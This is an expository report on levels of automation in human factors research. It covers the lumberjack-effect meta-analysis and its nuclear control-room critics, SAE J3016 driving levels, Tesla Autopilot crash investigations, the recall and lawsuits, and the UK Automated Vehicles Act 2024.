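A driving level doesn't specify how often a car needs help, but a scale with such omissions can still be useful if a system's position on it predicts something that matters. The best-known prediction is that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and the workload of the person working with it falls, but that person loses situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and copes worse when the automation fails.

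A higher level of automation should improve human performance more while the automation works and harm it more when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the tallest trees fall hardest. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons with the more highly automated version should be faster and more accurate while the software works, but their performance should suffer more if it makes an error. The usual explanation is that a person with less to do turns their attention to other work, stops following the automated task, and then has to take it back without knowing its current state.

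### The 2014 meta-analysis

Some experiments had found the trade-off, some had not, and some had suggested that medium levels of automation were best. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results in a meta-analysis. They searched a psychology database, went through journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for reports that had not been formally published. They kept the 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The participants in 14 of these were students.

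Their "degree of automation" combines the four stages of work with the level of automation at each stage. A system has a higher degree than another if it reaches a higher level at the same stage, works at a later stage, or both. Medical software that recommends a treatment therefore has a higher degree than software that only offers a diagnosis.

Onnasch and colleagues accepted that some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. The email filter and the filing rule that illustrated the four stages are such a pair, because the filter does more of the analysis but only the rule acts without asking. Ranking them would require a common numerical scale for stages and levels, which Onnasch and colleagues doubted anyone could build. None of the 18 studies compared such a pair, though a buyer choosing between real products may well have to.

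For each study, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to +1, when they match. Two systems shared a rank for results unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Suppose a study compares three systems, and only the most automated does significantly better than the others. Of the three pairs, two are in the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

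Tau measures only order, so a system that saves its users a second gets the same score as one that saves them a minute, as long as both differences are significant. Onnasch and colleagues chose it because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. They then averaged tau across the studies with equal weight.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | Studies with positive, zero and negative tau |
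|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12, 3, 1 |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 2, 2, 5 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 3, 5, 0 |
| Secondary task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2, 4, 5 |

Most of the averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but their statistical support is uneven. Onnasch and colleagues tested only for effects in that direction and reported p-values of 0.0005 for routine performance on the main task, 0.031 for performance after a breakdown and 0.049 for situation awareness. A test for effects in either direction would give about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness.

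The workload result is weaker than their table suggests. The table lists a t value of −1.28 for 12 studies, with a probability of 0.056, but that t value gives a probability of about 0.11 even in a one-tailed test. The evidence that automation helps while it works is therefore much better than the evidence for the other parts of the prediction.

The measures of situation awareness and of performance during automation failures also partly overlap. Besides testing directly what people knew, Onnasch and colleagues counted certain errors as lost situation awareness, such as following wrong advice without noticing. But a person who follows wrong advice has also performed badly during an automation failure. Any correlation between the two measures may be partly because they include some of the same mistakes, and it doesn't establish that losing awareness caused the bad performance.

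### Where the harm appeared

Onnasch and colleagues looked for a point at which the harm to performance became worse, and found one between automating the analysis of information and automating the choice of action. For the six studies that compared systems on either side of that point, they report an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with −0.34 in the full set. They suggest that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, and so find it easier to take over.

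For a hospital, this would mean that software that recommends a treatment carries more risk than software that only diagnoses. If the software fails, a doctor who has been choosing the treatments should be better prepared to continue without it.

The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six studies, because the others didn't measure the main task after a breakdown. The two studies had tau values of −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis and fits the explanation about attention, but two experiments from one research group can't establish it for every kind of work.

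The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the advice to choose a medium level of automation. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, with no level below which the benefits came without it. Onnasch and colleagues recommended instead that where it matters that people can take over from the automation, they should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

They also looked for other influences, but expertise, practice time, the number of tasks and the design of the displays made no clear difference. The evidence on expertise is weak because only four of the studies used people other than students, and only one of those four measured performance after a breakdown.

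### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning concentrate on those four studies. They point out that routine performance improved with more automation in one, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. Three measured situation awareness and found no effect. The study that included a breakdown, which tested air traffic controllers, found no effect on anything it measured.

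Leaving out these four studies makes the lumberjack effect look stronger. The average tau for routine performance rises from 0.51 to 0.66, and for situation awareness it goes from −0.29 to −0.40. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may work for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they object to using it for cockpits and control rooms.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists simulator studies going back to 1997, on subjects such as trust, procedures and teamwork. One result was that the effect of a handheld device on people's understanding of the plant depended on their role in the crew, so a single level of automation for the whole control room could not show which crew members had lost track of the plant's state.

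They then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Expert operators worked on realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. According to Wickens and colleagues, a computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Each condition had eight crews, and the same crews worked under several conditions (a repeated-measures design). At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

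| Measure | Result as automation increased |
|---|---|
| Handling the valve failure | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Situation awareness | Improved |
| Operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" | Worsened |

The improvement in situation awareness was large. In what seems to be an early report of the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning give a partial eta-squared of 0.30, meaning the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation not explained by other known sources. The operators' ratings suggested the opposite, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because the crews' performance had not suffered. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

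### Why the results differ

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their model, mainly because the model is about what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator, the valve failed and the procedure system kept working, so it would not be surprising if crews with more help handled the broken valve just as well or better.

This is their strongest objection. It leaves Jamieson and Skraaning with the narrower result that crews with more automated procedures were not measurably worse at dealing with a fault in the plant. That has some practical value for an engineer who wants to know whether automated procedures will leave operators helpless when a pump breaks, but not for one worried about an error in the procedures themselves.

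The two sides have kept arguing about what counts as a failure. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures after examining several airline accidents in which the failures were more complex than a machine stopping. In most of the failures in the meta-analysis, the automation simply stopped and the person returned to manual control. More complex failures may be harder to notice, so the meta-analysis could understate the danger in real work as easily as overstate it.

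The measure of situation awareness is also disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The operators were licensed, and their general knowledge of the plant would have helped them judge importance, so the measure is a doubtful guide to what they knew about the plant's current state. But if the same crews worked under several conditions, general knowledge alone doesn't explain why scores rose with the degree of automation. The automation may have helped them see which readings mattered.

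Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. In a simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions, the true average difference would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions to have an 80% chance of being detected. Moderate harm could easily go unnoticed, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there was no harm, although a Bayesian analysis could estimate how far the data favour that conclusion. Low power can't explain the improvement in situation awareness, which was significant and opposite to the prediction.

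The experiment also could not show a trade-off, because a trade-off requires both a gain and a loss. Jamieson and Skraaning state in their 2020 paper that they did not measure routine performance. This is hard to reconcile with their 2018 table, which has a zero in the routine performance column for what seems to be the same experiment.

The two remaining explanations are expertise and complexity. Licensed operators have years of practice and may recover from a failure more easily because they know how to do the job by hand. Alternatively, a nuclear plant may be so complex that the degree of automation matters less than everything else in the control room. Jamieson and Skraaning favour complexity, arguing that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple tasks can't be scaled up. The existing experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the experts mostly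 did the complex tasks and the students did the simple ones.

A better test would give licensed crews the same four versions of the procedure system, then have the system skip a step or report a closed valve as open. Researchers would also need to time the crews on ordinary days and ask them for current readings as well as important ones. If the crews with the most automation caught these errors as often as the others, that would be strong evidence against the lumberjack model in control rooms. Wickens and colleagues call the question open and ask for more research of this type.

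### The 2018 debate over levels

Much of this argument began in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had tested levels of automation since the 1990s, wrote the opening article. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises the criticisms he listed, including that levels don't specify who is responsible for the outcome and are based on the wrong design question.

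Kaber wanted to keep levels of automation but improve them by describing each in more detail, including how people respond to it. Kaber (2019) explains in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that for cars, this meant stating how each division of work would affect the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness in both normal and abnormal conditions.

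Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone would ever collect the data. They quoted a 1985 complaint that methods of function allocation assumed large amounts of data on human performance that did not exist and "probably never will", and they saw little improvement more than thirty years later. More detailed levels would need even more data, because each new category needs its own experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defended levels of automation as useful and said that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that a model that predicts badly is not useful, especially in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Their reply is persuasive for control rooms, where a wrong prediction could give engineers false confidence. It is less persuasive for simpler work, where they say the meta-analysis gives designers some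 valid guidance. Designers still have to divide the work between people and automation, and weak evidence about the direction of an effect can be better than none.

Christopher Miller argued that the relationship between people and automation is continuous and has many dimensions, and that dividing it into levels ignores the differences within each level. He, too, used an email filter as his example, and thought that even assigning a separate level to each stage of each component hid important details about how the filter interacted with its user.

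Miller accepted that leaving out detail is useful when it exposes a cause the detail was hiding. But researchers have to know which details matter before they can leave out the rest, and he did not think they knew enough. He therefore wanted them to develop better models before defining levels of automation, the reverse of the usual order.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to Kaber that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would address some of the concerns about its usefulness. According to Kaber, Wickens wanted these changes partly because people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next. The boundary between analysis and action is the kind of simplification Miller would accept if it held up. It replaces many levels with the single question of whether the machine chooses what to do. Two experiments on breakdowns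 are not enough to establish whether it holds up.

Other critics thought levels of automation distracted designers from questions they needed to ask. Jamieson and Skraaning had helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, and needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represented them all. They also needed to know whether one operator should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

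Kaber's summary of the issue includes several similar complaints. Neelam Naikar objected that levels of automation describe who does a job but not who could do it, which matters when a crew has to reorganise in an emergency. Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. John Lee wanted designers to study the whole network of people and machines, because a car's automation also has to deal with the vehicles around it.

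According to Kaber, Mica Endsley still found levels useful but wanted a larger model that also covered the interface and how people and automation interact. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she treats the level of autonomy as one of several design choices, along with which functions to automate and when. This addresses the complaint that levels are too narrow but also concedes most of it, because if the display and the timing matter too, the level alone won't predict which of two systems is safer.

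Endsley also describes an "automation conundrum", which *From Here to Autonomy* sets out in similar terms. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely people are to know what is going on and be able to take over. This resembles the lumberjack effect but adds reliability as a second cause. A machine that fails once a year gives its operator less reason to watch than one that fails every morning, even if both do the same share of the work. If an experiment raises the level of automation and the reliability together, researchers can't tell which of them did the harm.

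Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the original ten levels, offered a more modest defence. EE World quotes his view that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective" and that designing large systems will mostly remain a matter of experience, art and trial and error. This answers the charge that the levels have failed as a science, since he doesn't claim they could be one, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use them to predict what operators will do.

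By 2019 Kaber had matched most of the competing methods to stages of a system's development. He recommended using levels of automation early, when engineers are considering how to divide the work, and adding methods such as Lee's network analysis as the design became more detailed. Later, engineers would watch how people used the system and correct the models with real data. The plan is sensible, but he did not test whether teams that followed it built better systems.

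### Levels as predictions and levels as vocabulary

Research on cars suggests that the same degree of automation can have different effects depending on what drivers do with their attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, and of highly automated driving. With both, drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Drivers with adaptive cruise control still had to attend to the road, while highly automated driving let them look elsewhere, "for better or worse".

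The results for partly automated cars remain mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not.

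A fixed level may also be the wrong thing to test if the division of work can change. In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more or less of a task as conditions change. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found that this generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Limited research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. An adaptive system could run at a high level for most of a shift and still keep its operator in practice by handing back some of the work. Its highest level would therefore be a poor guide to how well the operator would cope with a failure.

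Levels of automation therefore have some support as predictors in simple tasks, where more automation usually means better routine performance and often means more trouble after a breakdown. But the evidence only ranks the levels, and most design decisions depend on how much they differ. Suppose a higher level saves ten seconds on every ordinary task and adds five minutes whenever the automation fails. It saves time overall only if it fails on fewer than one task in 31. The rank correlations in the meta-analysis don't measure either of these times. They also come from comparisons in which only the automation changed, while competing products usually differ in their displays, reliability and training as well.

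Levels of automation can be a useful vocabulary even if they don't predict how well operators will perform. Two engineers can agree that a system will "recommend but not act", and so settle part of its design, without knowing how operators will respond. The terms need to be clear and fit the systems people are describing.

Attempts to use levels as a practical vocabulary have had mixed results. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a workshop on automated oil drilling in September 2014 where the speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful. Nobody said yes, although the industry's technical group had been discussing them for five or six meetings. They also cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written levels into their cockpit policies. Several of these airlines dropped the levels because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions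 in different combinations, which can't be ranked in a single order. The revised policies let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. A pilot can tell a colleague which controls still need manual operation by saying "autopilot on, automatic throttle off", but not by giving a level number.

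## Driving automation levels and the misuse of Tesla Autopilot

While several airlines dropped automation levels from their cockpit policies, the car industry settled on one scale, standard J3016, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in 2014. Its six levels define what the driver and the system should each do while a driving feature is switched on. Autopilot, a driver assistance system from the US carmaker Tesla, is at level 2, so the driver has to supervise it all the time. Many drivers did not, and US investigators spent years working out how far Autopilot's design was to blame.

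### Four questions and six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the driving task into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events on it. Choosing a destination is not part of the task. A feature's level depends on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the feature cannot continue, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions.

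| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the car asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
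| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Adaptive cruise control is at level 1 because it controls speed but does not steer. A level 2 feature controls speed and steers but cannot recognise every hazard, so the driver must keep watching. At level 3, the person may look away but must respond when the car signals them to take over or when something obviously breaks, such as the suspension. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, so anyone inside is a passenger.

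A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, which can include the type of road, speed, weather, light and lane markings. SAE International accepts that these conditions are separate from the division of roles, and explains that it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. An accurate description therefore needs both, as in "level 3 in slow motorway traffic in good weather". A buyer who reads only "level 3" learns very little about when they could use the feature.

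The level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 assistance on the motorway, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and level 4 parking. This avoids the Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole vehicle one level.

A standards reseller lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) as the current revision. It keeps the six levels but replaces their short names with plainer descriptions. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", becomes driver support for steering and speed, with "continual driver supervision necessary". The old name left out this need for supervision, which is the most important fact about level 2 for drivers. SAE International warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, and that the document is not a safety standard.

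### Roles instead of grades

In the 2021 edition of its definitions, SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name different arrangements without ranking them. People often read a level as a mark for quality, but a level 4 system is not necessarily safer or harder to build than a level 2 system. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed courses behind barriers, are at level 4. A level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more advanced technology than they do.

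After a crash, an investigator can use the roles to establish who should have been watching the road without first measuring how well the system could detect it. SAE International limits the roles to the technical operation of the vehicle, so they do not settle legal blame, but legislators can base laws on them.

The drawback is that a level describes only what the designers intended. The manufacturer assigns it, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A level 2 car would remain at level 2 even if every owner stopped watching the road. Similarly, a driver who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still responsible for taking over.

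The levels are also more ordered than bus routes. At each higher level, the machine keeps the tasks it had at the level below and either gains another or works in more places. SAE International, describing how it adapted an earlier German scale, mentions distinctions that "provide for a step-wise progression through the levels". The steps measure how much work the designers have assigned to the machine and do not rank systems by merit.

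### What critics object to

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, reviewed the published criticisms and held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, public bodies and car companies. They cite, for example, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), who argued that the levels imply that automation increases in a straight line, that it directly replaces human work and that more automation is better. Stayton and Stilgoe also objected that the scale neglects roads, infrastructure and cooperation between people and machines.

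SAE International explicitly rejects the idea that higher levels are better, but it does so on page 36 of a technical document that a buyer comparing advertisements for "level 2" and "level 3" cars is unlikely to read. The complaint about roads is a valid criticism of how people use the standard, because they usually quote the level alone, but not of the standard itself, which requires a statement of conditions alongside the level.

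The complaint about cooperation is harder to answer. Suppose a steering wheel pushes against the driver's hands when the car drifts, so that the driver and the car are steering at the same time. The push might be a faint nudge or strong enough that the driver has to fight it, but the scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

Experts also disagree about how to classify lane keeping assistance. Kim and colleagues classify it as level 1 because it helps the driver keep the car centred in its lane, while SAE International excludes it from the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. Both can be right, since people use the same name for systems that steer continuously and systems that only correct a drift. A driver who knows only the name cannot tell which kind they have.

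Carmakers have also added their own category, "Level 2+", which usually refers to advanced level 2 systems, some of which let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The standard forbids fractional or qualified levels because they blur the division of roles between driver and car. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), a United Nations regulation now allows hands-free motorway driving, and lane changes that the car starts itself, as long as the car monitors the driver constantly. Hands-free driving may feel much like level 3, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road, which level 3 does not require.

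Kim and colleagues conclude that finding a clearly better classification is difficult. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed three modes for the public, called assisted, automated and autonomous driving, which describe the driver's job in plain terms. A European project called MEDIATOR also simplified the scale, but it put levels 3 and 4 in one category, which would hide whether the person in the driver's seat may sleep. The evidence from Kim and colleagues has a gap, because the experts in the workshop spoke for ordinary drivers instead of asking them.

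### When nobody answers a level 3 car

At level 3, safety depends on a driver who has been free to look away from the road. Kim and colleagues cite Inagaki and Sheridan (2019), who argue that the level poorly describes the driver's actual authority and involvement. That argument depends on what the car does if the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over.

Suppose the driver fails to respond in time with probability *p*. A successful takeover has value *a*, a safe stop by the car has value *b*, and a moving car with nobody in charge has value −*c*. If the car switches its automation off at the deadline even when the driver hasn't taken over, the expected value of a takeover request is (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*. If the car keeps driving until the driver takes over, and stops safely if they never do, the expected value is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. The second design is better by *p*(*b* + *c*),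 which is positive if drivers sometimes fail to respond in time.

If 10,000 cars each make one request a day and drivers miss 2% of them, the first design leaves 200 moving cars a day with nobody in charge. A third design lets the driver refuse the request, after which the car stops itself. This helps a driver who is awake but unsure, though not one who is asleep. The comparison assumes that drivers respond equally often under every design. They might respond less often if they knew the car would stop anyway, which would reduce the advantage of the safer designs.

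The argument was about the 2016 edition of J3016, and the 2021 edition resolves part of it. A car that prompts the driver to take over but can always stop safely by itself is now clearly at level 4. A level 3 car may also have a backup, such as stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on, but the definition does not require one. Two cars could therefore both be at level 3 even if one stops when its driver is asleep and the other switches off.

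Few drivers have had the chance to use level 3 automation. S&P Global reports that BMW and Mercedes-Benz both charged €6,000 to €7,000 for level 3 systems that worked only in good weather on approved German motorways and, until recently, only up to 60 km/h. BMW is dropping its system from the updated 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with its S-Class and EQS. Demand was weak and the hardware was expensive. S&P Global also points to liability, which falls on the manufacturer while a level 3 system is driving. At level 2, liability stays with the driver, so a carmaker has a financial reason to keep a very capable system at that level.

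### The Williston crash, 2016

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry turned across his path, and the car hit its trailer, killing him. EHS Today (2017) reports that he had set the speed to 74 mph and had not tried to control the car for at least two minutes before the crash.

The driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, or about 1% of the time. The car detected hands by the force on the steering wheel, so it could have missed a hand resting lightly on the rim. Force is also a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message.

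Two US agencies investigated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, examined whether the car was defective. According to Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver did not brake or steer. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

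The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the causes of accidents but cannot order recalls, reached a broader conclusion that September in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

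Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) explains that the crash happened on a divided highway with occasional intersections, and that Tesla had told owners not to use Autopilot on such roads. The software let them do so anyway. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told Good Morning America, "The system gave far too much leeway to the driver to divert his attention."

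The NTSB recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using systems like Autopilot on roads they were not designed for. J3016 requires features at levels 3 and 4 to enforce their own operating conditions, but leaves this to the driver at levels 1 and 2. A feature that drivers can use on unsuitable roads can therefore still qualify as level 2. An engineer could have learned from the standard that Autopilot might not limit itself to suitable roads, but an owner could not have learned this from the level number.

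### NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance had repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It reviewed 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 and set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

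| Type of crash | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The Tesla left a slippery road | 145 | 31% |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had cancelled the automatic steering without meaning to | 111 | 24% |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA could examine in detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. A car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres in five seconds, which is usually enough for an attentive driver to brake.

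NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. A weakly monitored system that runs almost anywhere would be less dangerous if it were limited to slow traffic or if it quickly detected that the driver had looked away. NHTSA also found that Tesla's system was an outlier compared with other companies' level 2 systems.

The crash counts are better evidence for this explanation than for any claim about how dangerous Autopilot was overall. They do not include the distance driven with Autopilot on, so they cannot give a crash rate to compare with ordinary driving. Tesla also learned mainly of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, so the true number was probably higher. But NHTSA was asking why drivers failed to react to hazards in plain view, and an overall crash rate would not have answered that.

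In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot. According to the recall notice, the controls on the steering feature might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used the steering feature away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

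### The recall, the courts and the name

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and cars with the update had continued to crash. NHTSA asked Tesla about 20 of these crashes. That number alone is not enough to tell whether the update helped, because even a remedy that halved the crash rate would leave many crashes in a fleet of two million cars. A proper test would compare crashes per mile with the steering feature on, and how long drivers looked away from the road, before and after the update.

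Juries have disagreed about who is to blame for crashes involving Autopilot. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash and the driver 67%. The driver was using Autopilot and reached for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction, killed a woman standing by the road and badly injured her companion. Tesla's share of the victims' $129 million in losses was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

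This split of responsibility resembles the NTSB's 2017 finding that both the driver's inattention and the car's design contributed to the crash. A level of automation cannot produce such a split, because it makes the driver responsible for watching the road without settling whether the manufacturer should have foreseen that some drivers would stop watching.

In a separate case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, and threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot with new cars in the United States and Canada. The following month the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot"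 in its California marketing, and dropped the threat. Tesla's more capable system, now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", is also at level 2, so "Supervised" describes the driver's job better than "Full Self-Driving" does.

### What drivers infer from a name

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether a system's name alone affects what people think it can do. It surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five level 2 systems, including Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. Each person answered questions about two of the names without learning which company made the system or what it did.

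Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, versus about 3% for the other systems. All five systems were at level 2, so the differences came from the names, or from what people had already heard about products with those names.

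The second possibility is important because Autopilot was by far the most famous of the five. Some respondents may have been thinking of news reports or online videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel. The survey also measured beliefs rather than behavior, and most respondents did not own such a car. Owners have a manual and receive warnings while driving, but after months of uneventful trips they may come to think the warnings are unnecessary.

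Kim and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. Names containing "auto" or "automatic" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely than names containing "assist". In a 2021 study, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, although no level 3 car had yet gone on sale in Europe. Some of them may have understood "self-driving" more broadly. SAE International advises against the term because some people apply it to any car that does part of the driving, and such cars were already on sale.

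The official level names are not much clearer. Kim and colleagues report that Seppelt and colleagues (2019) looked for better terms and found that the existing ones worked for levels 0 and 5, where either the driver or the car does everything. Seppelt and colleagues found no ideal term for levels 2, 3 or 4, the levels where a driver might misunderstand the system.

### Proficiency, trustworthiness or flexibility

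The Air Force's three requirements help separate Autopilot's problems, although Zacharias and colleagues did not write them for cars. Autopilot had limited proficiency. Neither it nor the emergency braking responded to the lorry at Williston, and the 145 crashes on slippery roads suggest that the system could not always cope with poor grip. But level 2 features are limited by definition, and the driver is there to make up for those limits. Limited proficiency becomes dangerous when the driver is not ready to intervene or the system is used on a road it was not designed for.

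The main failure was a lack of trustworthiness, because Autopilot neither checked properly that drivers were watching the road nor helped them judge when to depend on it. It measured the force on the steering wheel, which was a poor guide to where the driver was looking. It also kept working on roads where Tesla advised against using it, so drivers could reasonably have taken its smooth operation as a sign that it suited the road.

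Long periods without trouble probably made this worse, because drivers could learn little from them about how the system handles a rare hazard such as a lorry crossing the road. If Autopilot had shown more clearly which hazards it could not detect, drivers' trust could have depended more on the type of hazard, a quality Lee and See call specificity.

Flexibility played a smaller part. In the 111 crashes in which drivers accidentally cancelled the steering, control passed to them without their knowledge. The car therefore had some peer flexibility, but it failed to make the change of role clear. A more flexible car that slowed down and stopped when its driver did not respond could have prevented some of the frontal crashes.

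Anyone who had read the definition of level 2 could tell that the system's proficiency was limited, but not that drivers would stop watching the road, because the definition gives drivers that job without estimating how well they do it. Two level 2 systems can differ greatly in how they guard against this. One might use a camera to check the driver's eyes and work only on motorways, while the other checks only for hands on the steering wheel and works almost anywhere. A buyer comparing them would need to know how quickly each one detects that the driver has looked away, what it does next, and where it will not operate.

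### Britain's legal test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, uses a self-driving test instead of levels. To pass, a vehicle must have been designed or intended by its manufacturer to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately.

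Autopilot fails the test because its driver has to monitor the road. A more capable system would also fail if it still needed a driver to watch it. Unlike a J3016 level, the result also depends on what the vehicle can do and is decided by the government instead of the manufacturer. The government assesses a vehicle for particular places and circumstances, so a car could qualify as self-driving on motorways but not in towns.

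The government has to judge safety against a published set of principles. Under the Act, these must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act doesn't say how to measure safety, which may be the hardest part because serious crashes are rare and a new vehicle has a short record.

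Once the government has authorised a vehicle, the Act divides responsibility among defined roles.

| Role | Who it is | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | The vehicle continues to pass the test and drives safely and legally |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control | Takes over when the vehicle properly asks; remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts |
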